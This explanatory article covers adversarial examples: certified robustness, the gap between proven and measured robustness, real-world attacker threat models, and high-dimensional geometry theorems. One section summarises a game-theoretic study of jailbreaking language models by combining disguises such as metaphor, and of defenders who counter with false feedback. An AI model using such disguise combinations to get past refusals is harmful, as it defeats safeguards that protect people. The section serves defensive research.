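Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. Suppose σ is 0.5, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the network labels 99 per cent of the noisy copies "ship" and 1 per cent "frog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so

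R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16.

The formula assumes the worst network consistent with these probabilities. That network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. Moving the ship image a distance r towards this boundary lowers the probability of "ship" from Φ(2.326) to Φ(2.326 − r/σ). The vote is tied when r reaches 2.326σ, which is again about 1.16.

This radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Within a distance of 1.16, an attacker could change each of the ship image's 3,072 values by about 5 levels, or change a single value from black to white. Changing every value by 8 levels gives a distance of 1.74, so this certificate does not cover the whole 8/255 budget.

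No one can compute pA exactly for a large network, so the system calculates a conservative lower bound from samples. To be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.99, it needs 688 noisy copies if the network labels every one "ship", and more if any label differs. Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 copies for each certificate, whereas an ordinary prediction takes one run. Even if the network gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the method can certify a radius of at most about 1.9 with σ = 0.5.

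The remaining 0.1 per cent is the certificate's probability of error. If a defender certifies 10,000 images at this level, the expected number of faulty certificates is at most 10. The defender can reduce this risk by drawing more samples, but neither more samples nor a larger radius of noise removes it.

Smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it needs only the network's outputs. In 2019 Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. An attacker who spreads a change of that size evenly over an image's 150,528 values can alter each by only a third of a level on the 0–255 scale. A larger σ can certify larger changes, but it usually lowers accuracy because the added noise makes images harder to recognise.

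### How much robustness costs

Measured robustness is still much higher than proven robustness at the same budget. In the table, "clean accuracy" is the share of unaltered test images that the model labels correctly. The proven figures count only correctly labeled images for which a verifier has proved local robustness.

| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
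| CIFAR-10, 8/255, most robust model | 93.6% | 75.28% | Measured with AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | Proved |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | Proved |
| ImageNet, 4/255, average of 30 models | 73.12% | 46.69% | Measured with AutoAttack |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | Proved |

The measured figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The proven figures come from Ladner and colleagues. TinyImageNet is a version of ImageNet with smaller images and only 200 classes.

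Slow verifiers explain almost none of the 40-point gap between measured and proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With up to 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 1.34 per cent of the images. If all of those were robust, the proven figure would rise only from 35.49 to 36.83 per cent. The verified model is itself less robust than the best adversarially trained one. Its training method keeps the bounds tight, which makes proofs possible but seems to leave the network with less capacity to recognise images.

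Computing time matters more at a perturbation limit of 2/255. A wider network had higher clean accuracy (85.37 per cent) but lower proven accuracy (60.28 per cent). The verifier timed out on another 14.33 per cent of images, so the wider network could be the more robust of the two even though the verifier couldn't prove it in the time allowed.

Bunzel also measures how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images, which papers on defences rarely report. The most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4 per cent of unaltered images wrong, against 0.5 per cent for the best ordinary model. Some of this difference comes from the choice of network. When Bunzel compares robust models with ordinary models of the same or similar design, the robust models are on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.52 points less accurate on ImageNet. The ten most robust ImageNet models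 are on average 13.06 points less accurate than the best ordinary one.

Whether a guarantee is worth the loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how often attacks occur. Goodfellow suggests choosing the model with the best accuracy on the expected mixture of clean and attacked inputs, if all errors are equally harmful. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets every attacked image wrong, the adversarially trained model becomes a better choice than the ordinary one once attacks make up about 7 per cent of inputs. The model with proven accuracy at 8/255 becomes better than the ordinary one only when attacks exceed about 54 per cent. A proof is worth more than this comparison implies if a single error could be disastrous, as in an aircraft, but it would be hard to justify for a photo-sorting service.

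### Certificates for text

None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves verifying a large language model. The closest one, safeNLP, concerns two small classifiers that could filter the inputs to a larger system. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. Each has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons and about 4,000 parameters.

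A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which the benchmark reduces to 30 values. Each sentence also has variants, some with altered characters or words and others rephrased by another language model, all meant to keep its meaning. The benchmark uses the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains the embeddings of all these versions. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same, correct label.

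The winner settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples to 662. Each proof covers every point in one box, including points that no sentence produces. It doesn't cover rewordings whose embeddings fall outside the box or the language model that computes the embeddings, and it doesn't limit what a chatbot might write after the filter accepts a question. A counterexample may be harmless, because there may be no sentence that produces that point.

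### Inputs that nobody can list

In June 2017, Goodfellow and Papernot objected that local certificates cover only the neighbourhoods of chosen inputs, and that nobody can list every input around which a model should be stable.

Statistics provides a partial answer for photographs that arrive at random. If a verifier certifies 66.04 per cent of 10,000 randomly drawn test images, the share it would certify among new photographs from the same source is very likely within a percentage point of that. The defender can therefore put a limit on the average risk without listing the photographs. This offers less protection against an attacker who can choose which photograph to alter, because the attacker can look for one without a certificate.

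A stronger answer is to try to certify each input as it arrives, which avoids having to list legitimate inputs in advance. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack also checks inputs on arrival, but it uses an exact attack instead of a certificate. To certify a received image x′, the defender tries to prove that the model gives the same label to every image within ε of it. If the proof succeeds, a change of up to ε cannot have altered the label, even if the defender has never seen the original photograph x. If the proof fails, the system can refuse to answer.

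As with Counter-Attack, larger changes can still succeed, and an attacker can cause refusals. To be sure that the system will accept every altered version of x, the defender needs the label to stay constant within a distance of 2ε from x, because x′ may already be ε away. Each prediction also takes a lot of computation, since it requires either a formal proof or thousands of noisy copies of the input.

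### Changes that preserve meaning

Goodfellow and Papernot also objected to the shape of the regions, which are small "norm balls" containing everything within a fixed distance of an input. The true set of ship images around a photograph of a ship is presumably larger, with an irregular shape that is hard to specify.

In Goodfellow's example from the MNIST digits, a certain 4 and a certain 9 are only 2.83 apart in Euclidean distance, while random noise can move a 4 by 4.8 and still leave it recognisable as a 4. A Euclidean ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also contain a 9. The largest change in any single pixel is a better measure here, because it is 0.3 for the noise and at least 0.76 between digits of different classes in his experiment.

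Robustness under one measure of change does not ensure robustness under another. Madry and colleagues' MNIST model resisted attacks that limited how much each pixel could change, but other researchers broke it with attacks that limited the sum of the changes. Goodfellow pointed out that every certificate available in 2018 had the same weakness, and called for proofs based on something other than local smoothness.

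Some verifiers now prove properties about realistic changes to an image rather than arbitrary pixel changes. One competition benchmark attaches a classifier of handwritten digits to a second network that slants the digits in realistic ways, so verifying the two together covers a range of slants. The winner proved 64 of 72 properties and disproved the other 8. Another benchmark considers small movements of a camera in a room. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties, but the movements were as small as 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

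These properties are closer to what a defender cares about, but someone still has to define them. The proof about slanted digits covers only the slants that the second network can produce, and it does not show that these include every slant a person's handwriting might have. The difficulty is now in describing a realistic set of changes rather than in choosing a distance.

### How far local certificates reach

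Certifying more test images would not produce a guarantee for all images. Even certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255 would cover at most about 10³⁷⁸⁴ of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Most of the rest are static, but they also include nearly every photograph people might take. Two photographs of different ships usually differ by much more than 8 levels in at least one value, so their certified regions don't connect. Larger regions would help only up to a point, and geometry may limit their size.

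Comprehensive guarantees are possible when the input domain is small and someone can write down what counts as correct. The ACAS Xu networks, which give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions, take only five numbers as input. In the 2026 competition, three tools proved or disproved all 186 of the networks' properties, with a limit of about two minutes for each. Another benchmark, cersyve, uses control systems with two to six inputs and requires a safety property to hold throughout a bounded state space, not just around examples. The winning tool proved the property for six networks and found violations in the other six. These proofs depend on an accurate description of how the physical system moves.

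No one has a comparable definition of a ship. For photographs, the most comprehensive guarantee available comes from checking each input as it arrives. If someone changes a photograph by up to ε, the system either gives the label it would have given the original or gives no answer. This guarantee covers every photograph, including future ones, but the label may be wrong, and there may be no label at all. At ε = 8/255, a defender who built such a system from the certified models in the 2026 competition would start with a model that mislabels more than four in ten ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

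## The view that real attackers face harder conditions than the theory assumes

The guarantees for photographs protect against an attacker who takes an ordinary photograph and changes it by at most ε. Some researchers think this misdescribes both the attacker and the defender. Real attackers can often send inputs that aren't limited by ε, but they may also have to get past several other checks, pay for each attempt and risk discovery.

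Gilmer, Adams, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found that more than fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input, may change it by up to ε, and wins if the model makes a mistake. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real products whose attackers would have to follow these rules.

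### What attackers are free to send

One way to sort attackers is by what they may send to the model. The most restricted attacker must make an *indistinguishable perturbation*, a change to an input that no person could notice. One proposed example is a driver who alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it but a police officer notices nothing odd.

A *content-preserving perturbation* can be obvious as long as it keeps the input's content. For example, someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The viewers want the attacker to succeed and will accept a cropped picture if they can still see the fight.

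Other attackers don't have to start from any particular input. A *non-suspicious input* only has to seem real to a person, like a voicemail that sounds harmless but makes a voice assistant order something. A *content-constrained input* has to carry a particular payload. A spam email must advertise the product, but the spammer can write it from scratch. An *unconstrained input* can be anything. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its face recognition system whatever they like.

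Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. A subtle attack may go unnoticed for longer, but an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try an obvious one. Even the licence plate is a poor example, because people can review the photographs and a misread plate would draw their attention. The driver would do better to obscure the plate so that nobody could read it. They describe their examples as sketches, so they may have missed some cases. Two years later, though, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) still called it unclear how the standard threat model applied to deployed vision systems.

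### Attacks outside the budget

This freedom makes the defender's position worse than the theory suggests. Gilmer and colleagues tested Madry's MNIST model, which nobody had yet broken with perturbations within its limit, ε. They changed only the background around each digit, leaving the digit readable, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and typically succeeded within six attempts. Raising ε would not fix the background problem, because a region large enough to include the altered images would also include images of other digits.

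An attacker who can choose the input may not need to change it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker sends ordinary inputs and hopes the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, as they did in Bunzel's comparison.

Some attacks need no machine learning. Papers on defences often mention stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, takes no expertise and works whatever model the car uses. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind and some junctions lack them. If a car can cross a junction safely without seeing a stop sign, altering a sign is also less likely to endanger it.

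Attackers outside the laboratory also face limits that ε doesn't capture. A disguised malicious program still has to run. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that the inputs to a network intrusion detection model describe real traffic and depend on one another, so an attacker can't set each one freely. Physical attacks face further difficulties, such as changes in lighting and viewing angle. In the dataset behind *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing the risk of attacks, digital attacks succeed more often than physical ones in every domain.

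### What attackers do in practice

Most white-box attacks compute a gradient, which shows how to change each input value to move the model's output fastest in a chosen direction. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers use simpler tactics, and that security teams have therefore made adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

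Apruzzese and colleagues also examined phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 a security company's deep-learning detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 of these pages, and experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a few of the others and found evasion techniques known for decades.

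*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) describes the same 9,000 pages as having evaded the detector. They did evade the model, but the company's full system passed the doubtful cases to people. The sample also leaves out any page that the model confidently classed as safe, so a page made by someone who used gradients successfully would probably be missing.

A 2021 contest suggests how skilled attackers work when they can choose their method. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could not see inside, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries alone would therefore leave out the attackers' time. Of the 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found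 at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

*PhishLang* (2024) argues that real attackers prefer changes to a web page that work against many detectors, because targeting the values inside one detector requires access to its internal processing.

Recent papers still disagree about how much this should reassure defenders. *A No-Defense Defense* holds that gradient-based attacks on intrusion detectors are impractical, because outsiders can neither see the gradients nor freely query the system. It cites earlier work for its claim that there is no concrete evidence that real attackers use this method. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep the best ones, an automated search that doesn't require gradients.

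The absence of known cases is weak evidence, because a subtle attack that worked might never reach an incident database. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this limit on a slide near the end of their conference talk, where they ask whether real attackers compute gradients and answer, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

### Defences outside the model

A deployed model is usually one part of a larger system. Facebook's spam detection, another of the cases that Apruzzese and colleagues studied, has several layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The early layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the system through repeated queries. Few events reach the deep-learning models in the bottom layer. The system combines evidence from different layers and does not respond instantly, which makes it hard for a spammer to work out why a message was detected.

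How much the layers help depends on whether they fail on the same inputs. Suppose each of three layers misses one attack in ten. If their failures are independent, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If every layer misses the same attacks, one in ten gets through. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) observes that research on attacks against models and research on failures of whole systems have largely developed separately, with limited understanding of how such attacks lead to system failures.

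Layers are more likely to fail independently when they use different kinds of evidence. In *Hacking AI*, a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2020) gives the example of a car that misreads an altered stop sign. The car might still stop because its laser or radar detects crossing traffic, or because it is programmed not to cross a blind junction at speed. Lohn expects robustness to come mainly from this kind of design, although he thinks attackers generally have the advantage. An attacker may still fool several components or find one that the whole system depends on.

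Defenders can also log queries, limit how many each user may send, and ban anyone who behaves suspiciously. For example, a social media site might close an account the first time it uploads a prohibited image. But Lohn notes that a company that earns money each time someone uses its model has little reason to restrict use.

A stricter model can make the logs less useful. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) considers a filter that accepts only inputs very similar to legitimate ones. It is hard to evade, but an attacker who succeeds has learned what legitimate inputs look like. The attacks then blend in with ordinary traffic, and the defender struggles to detect them or retrain the model. Sethi and colleagues propose hiding which features matter most. Their model may be easier to evade, but the attacker learns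 less from it, so the attacks are easier to tell apart from legitimate inputs. This defense relies partly on secrecy, whereas under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers should assume that the attacker knows the system.

Defenders can update the model too. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors whose models keep changing. Lohn is less optimistic about updates in general, because retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack and attackers can usually act faster.

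### The cost of live attempts

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) argues that attackers who have to learn from live systems learn much more slowly than defenders. The argument concerns malware that adapts automatically. To find out whether a new variant works, the attacker has to run it on a defended machine, and every attempt risks exposing it. In Luo's laboratory, a ten-minute round produced one result per variant, while the defender could train as often as necessary on 884,000 stored ordinary events.

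Luo puts the defender's advantage in data at between 10⁴ and 10⁵ to one, and expects it to persist because better algorithms help both sides. Each detector update also makes some of the attacker's hard-won knowledge obsolete, so frequent small updates could be worthwhile even if each one barely improves detection.

The ratio is an estimate from a single-author preprint, and it compares different kinds of information. The defender learns what is normal from records of ordinary activity, while the attacker learns directly from a live attempt whether an attack works. The attacker also has much less to learn. An attacker who needs only one useful error can succeed with very little data, as the phishing contest's winners did with 320 queries. The defender's 884,000 events may include nothing like the next attack.

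Luo's argument applies less to human attackers, who can reason about a target without interacting with it. Luo thinks this explains why people still run the most sophisticated intrusions.

### Giving the attacker false feedback

A defender who controls what the attacker sees can also mislead them. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this idea for language models that should refuse harmful requests. In the paper's game, an attacker has a goal and disguises the request with one or more "skills", such as metaphor. The defender divides a fixed amount of effort among the possible pairings of goals and disguises. The attacker then uses the disguise with the weakest defence.

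Let N be the number of possible disguises, counting each combination of skills as one disguise, and let p be the probability of the attacker's most common goal. If effort spent on one disguise gives no protection against any other, the attacker's success rate when both sides play their best is

1 − (c/N) × p.

Suppose there is only one goal, so p is 1, and the defender can block ten disguises completely. If the attacker has ten skills and uses one at a time, N is 10 and every attack fails. Combining the same skills in pairs gives 45 disguises and raises the attacker's success rate to 78 per cent. Combining them in threes gives 120 and raises it to 92 per cent. The defender has to cover every combination because the attacker needs only one that is weakly defended.

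False feedback removes this advantage. The defender makes one disguise appear to work, for example by accepting the request but returning a harmless, uninformative answer. The attacker then concentrates on that disguise, so the defender knows where to put its effort. In the example, one unit of effort now stops every attack, however many combinations exist. If there were 20 equally likely goals, ten units would stop half the attacks. Without the deception, an attacker using pairs of skills would succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

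Both results depend on strong assumptions. Training a model to resist one disguise may well help it resist similar ones, which would reduce the attacker's gain from combining them. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that combining many disguises can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker.

The deception works only while the attacker believes it. Wu and colleagues suggest that a false answer could pass for an ordinary mistake by the model, but an attacker who recognises it as useless will keep looking. Deception is unlikely to work when the attacker can check the result directly, as a thief can by seeing whether a phone has unlocked.

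### When the attacker can experiment offline

Many of these advantages depend on the attacker practising where the defender can watch. Working with an exact copy of an image classifier, Lohn needed about a second to make it label a photograph of a university building as a triceratops. An attacker without a copy can sometimes experiment on a similar model. Security software is often available for anyone to install. Luo tested malware against unmodified commercial products on an isolated network, where the vendors could not observe the attempts.

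The table shows which advantages survive if the attacker has an accurate copy of the model alone, or of all the system's automated parts.

| Defender's advantage | Attacker has the model | Attacker has all the automated parts |
|---|---|---|
| Logging and query limits | Lost until the real attempt | Lost until the real attempt |
| False feedback | Lost | Lost |
| Layered checks | Kept | Only checks by people remain |
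| Updates | Kept if the model has changed since | Kept if the system has changed since |

Luo's estimate of the defender's advantage in data no longer applies in either case, because the attacker can run as many trials as their computers allow without exposing anything. The combinations in Wu and colleagues' model become dangerous again because the attacker can search them without receiving false answers. Layered checks last longer because their rules, account histories and human reviewers are harder to copy than a model. Physical conditions and the need to deliver a working payload still constrain the attacker.

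Even a well-prepared attacker must eventually try the attack on the real system, where the defender may detect it and respond. This matters most for attacks that need to succeed many times. If a spammer sends a million messages, the defender may be able to block the later ones after seeing the first few thousand. Detection helps less against a thief who needs to unlock a stolen phone only once, because an update the next day comes too late.

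## How close an ordinary input lies to an error

Even when a classifier labels 99 per cent of ordinary images correctly, most of the images it gets right usually have a misclassified image close by. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) describes this puzzle with two quantities. The first is the error rate μ, the probability that the model mislabels a randomly drawn input, and the second is the average distance from such an input to the nearest misclassified input.

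In thousands of dimensions, errors can make up a tiny share of all inputs and still lie close to nearly every input. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure. Rare errors are often farther away in two or three dimensions. Most results about the effect use Euclidean distance, and those for images usually scale pixel values from 0 to 1.

### A sphere cut by a plane

Suppose a plane cuts off a cap containing 1 per cent of the surface of a sphere of radius 1. In three dimensions, the plane must be 0.98 from the centre, so the cap is a small patch around one pole.

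The ship photograph has 3,072 values, so the matching sphere has 3,072 dimensions. The squares of a point's coordinates must still add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Whichever direction we choose as "up", nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. Each coordinate roughly follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.018, and 1 per cent of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The plane that cuts off 1 per cent of the surface is therefore only 2.33 × 0.018 = 0.042 from the centre.

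If the cap is a model's error set, a step of length 1 from the centre in a random direction lands in it 1% of the time, while a step of only 0.042 straight towards the plane always reaches the boundary.

### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, apply this idea to noisy images. If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of a photograph's n values, then when n is large, nearly all the noisy copies lie about σ√n from the original, in a thin shell around it.

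Suppose also that the model is linear, so its decision boundary is flat, at a distance d from the photograph. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ. The model's error rate in the noise is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), which gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

This is the geometry behind randomised smoothing, used here to estimate where the errors are. If σ is 0.1 and the model mislabels 1 per cent of the noisy copies, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original, more than 20 times as far. In three dimensions, a typical noisy copy would be 0.17 from the original, closer than the error.

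The formula also shows why it is so hard to push errors further away. Doubling the distance from 0.23 to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate about 6,000-fold, from 1 per cent to about 1.6 in a million. Tripling the original distance requires an error rate of about 1.5 in a trillion.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers error sets of any shape, so it applies to neural networks, whose boundaries are curved. If a model's error rate on noisy copies of an input is μ, and μ is below one half, then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ). The median distance reaches this maximum when the boundary is flat.

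This theorem applies to the noisy copies, and the original photograph can be much further from an error. For example, a model could label everything within 5.71 of the photograph correctly and everything beyond that wrongly. With σ at 0.1, it would mislabel about 1 per cent of the noisy copies. A typical noisy copy would be less than 0.2 from an error, while the photograph would be 5.71 from one. Only experiments can show whether real photographs are as close to errors as their noisy copies, because that depends on the shape of real decision boundaries.

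### How well a flat boundary describes real models

Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary formula on models trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the amount of noise at which the model made errors 1 per cent of the time. They then used a gradient-based attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to what the formula predicts from that amount of noise.

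They also drew slices through the space around two images. In the CIFAR-10 slice, the formula predicted that the nearest error was 0.081 away, and the attack found one at 0.159. In the ImageNet slice, around a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted 0.246 and the attack found an error at 0.189. The CIFAR-10 prediction appears to be wrong, because the formula gives 0.115 for the stated error rate of 0.21 per cent, which is closer to what the attack found.

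These predictions have the right scale, but a defender could not rely on them. The attack on the panda targeted one label, "miniature poodle". When Ford and colleagues allowed any wrong label, the attack found an error only 0.024 away, a tenth of the predicted distance. A photograph can lie near several boundaries, and random noise may rarely cross the closest one.

For noisy images, all five models in the study came close to the theoretical maximum. Rearranging the errors would therefore gain little, so developers would have to reduce the number of errors. This is difficult even when they train on noisy images. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on noisy images, and at σ = 0.15 it labelled 99.9 per cent of the training images correctly but only 77.5 per cent of the test images.

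Defenders can also use the connection with noise as a simple test. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made a model more accurate in noise, as the inequality requires, but a group of defences that other researchers had already broken did not. Their developers could have discovered the problem by adding random noise, without designing an attack. The test can mislead, though, because Madry's adversarially trained MNIST model, whose boundary is far from flat, resisted small changes without becoming more accurate in noise.

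### Two concentric spheres

Nobody has a mathematical description of all photographs, so Gilmer and colleagues invented a task for which they knew the exact distribution of the data. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions on one of two concentric spheres, with radii 1 and 1.3. The model has to determine which sphere the point is on. It can do this perfectly by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

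They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no errors on the test points. They then ran an attack that could move a point only along its own sphere, so the correct answer could not change. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

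The isoperimetric argument explains how both results can be true. For a model with error rate μ on the inner sphere, the average distance to an error can be at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n.

If the network mislabels one point in ten million, this limit is 5.2/√500, or about 0.23. The measured 0.18 is therefore close to the best that any model with that error rate could achieve. Gilmer and colleagues then trained 60 networks of three designs, and the distances they measured were always close to the limit. A network with eight layers and 29 million parameters had much the same relationship between error rate and distance as one with a single hidden layer.

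The distance from an ordinary input to an error depends heavily on the number of dimensions. At 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7, and below 100 the attack found no errors, although it may have missed some.

One of the networks learned to solve this task perfectly, so errors are not inevitable. It squares its hidden values, and its output depends on 500 coefficients, one for each direction in the input space. It is correct everywhere if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, all 500 coefficients were in that range. When Gilmer and colleagues limited the training set to one million points, 325 coefficients were outside it, even though the estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. The network adds up 500 terms, so the effects of the wrong coefficients cancel out on a typical point, but an attacker can choose a point that lies mostly along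 the directions whose coefficients are wrong.

Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and kept training it. Its average loss kept improving, but within 1,000 steps it had adversarial examples again. Ordinary training reduces the average loss, which can make the worst case worse.

The same limit is much weaker for real images. On MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error set that contained 1 per cent of the digits but lay an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. In Goodfellow's example, a 4 and a 9 were only 2.83 apart, so a limit of 6.59 would still allow all the distance a defender could want. The limit is weaker because the spheres extend equally in every direction, whereas handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and very little in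 the rest. An error set at the far end of one of those few directions can be far from most digits. The error rate alone therefore can't explain why errors on MNIST are so close.

### Theorems that cover every classifier

Some theorems go further and show that, for certain kinds of data, every possible classifier has adversarial examples. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treat the possible images as a cube with one dimension for each pixel value. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, compared with an even spread over the whole cube. Consider any classifier that gives this class's label to less than half of the cube. If we draw a random image from the class, the probability that the classifier mislabels it, or mislabels something within ε of it, is at least

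1 − U × exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

This version includes a correction that *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) makes to the published formula. If ten classes each fill a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10, and at least 93 per cent of images are within a distance of 1 from a wrong label and 99.9 per cent are within 1.5. For comparison, opposite corners of the cube are 55 apart for images the size of the ship photograph.

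The proof uses the same idea as for the sphere and the plane. The images with other labels fill more than half of the cube, so expanding that region by ε covers almost all of it. A class that is spread out cannot fit in the small part that remains, so most of its images lie within ε of an image with another label.

The theorem applies even to a perfect classifier, because it counts any label other than the original image's class as an error. If the classes filled the cube, many images of ships would have true images of frogs right beside them, and a classifier that changed its answer between the two would be correct. But real photographs take up very little of the cube. When a class is packed into a small region, U becomes so large that the formula gives a meaningless negative probability. The formula also gives a negative number at 8/255, the usual limit on the change to each pixel, even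 when U is 1.

Shafahi and colleagues show that having many pixels does not by itself make errors inevitable. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that doubling an image's width this way doubles the distance at which errors become unavoidable. The image's length as a vector also doubles, so the attacker gains nothing. They also compared enlarged digits with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about the same number of values. The photographs were far easier to attack, which they attribute to the photographs' greater variety. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the measure of distance.

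*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes instead that a generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and that a small change in the numbers causes only a small change in the image. If the generator stretches distances by a factor of at most L, and no class makes up more than half of the images, then for any classifier, over 80 per cent of images are within 2L of an image that it labels differently. The more random numbers the generator uses, the smaller this distance is compared with the image as a whole.

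One estimate of the limit for CIFAR-10 used an image generator that takes 100 random numbers as input. For a quarter of the images, any classifier must change its label within a distance of 10 per cent of the length of the image vector. An attack needed a distance of only 0.02 per cent to fool an ordinary network and 0.2 per cent to fool an adversarially trained one. The theorem therefore allows a model about 50 times as robust as the adversarially trained network.

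In *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018), the theorem covers classes with a bell-shaped distribution, among others. Any classifier that makes some ordinary errors on such a class becomes vulnerable once the attacker's budget passes roughly

σ√(2 log(1/μ)),

where σ is the natural noise level of the class. At an error rate of 1 per cent this is about 3σ. As with the digits, the result is weaker if a class varies much more in some directions than in others. In that case σ has to be large enough for the direction in which the class varies most, and this raises the threshold.

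A later result, from *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020), applies even to models with no ordinary errors. The paper considers two equally common classes and pairs each image in one with an image in the other. If the images in a pair are within ε of each other, an attacker can turn one into the other, so every classifier must get at least one of them wrong under attack. If 20 per cent of pairs are this close in the pairing with the most close pairs, every classifier must be wrong on at least 10 per cent of images under attack.

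This limit applies only when images from different classes are close together. In Goodfellow's MNIST experiment, digits from different classes differed by at least 0.76 in some pixel. With the usual MNIST perturbation of up to 0.3 per pixel, no two of those digits from different classes would count as close, so the theorem would not rule out a perfectly robust classifier.

### Whether natural images meet the assumptions

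All these theorems depend on how spread out the data are, and several groups have tried to measure this. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimates concentration from samples of real datasets and concludes that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the best robust training methods fall far short of the limit that concentration implies. It also argues that this limit is unrealistic because it ignores the images' labels.

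*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts a large share of its probability into a very small volume. This condition is not sufficient, because the classes must also be well separated.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the volume condition on three sets of images: vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by ten AI image generators. For each class, they fitted a box around the images and calculated its volume. At 32 by 32 pixels, the average result for the seeds corresponds to a box filling about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ of the cube. The boxes shrank faster than exponentially as the resolution increased. For classes this compact, the formula from Shafahi and colleagues gives a negative probability, so it cannot show whether errors are avoidable.

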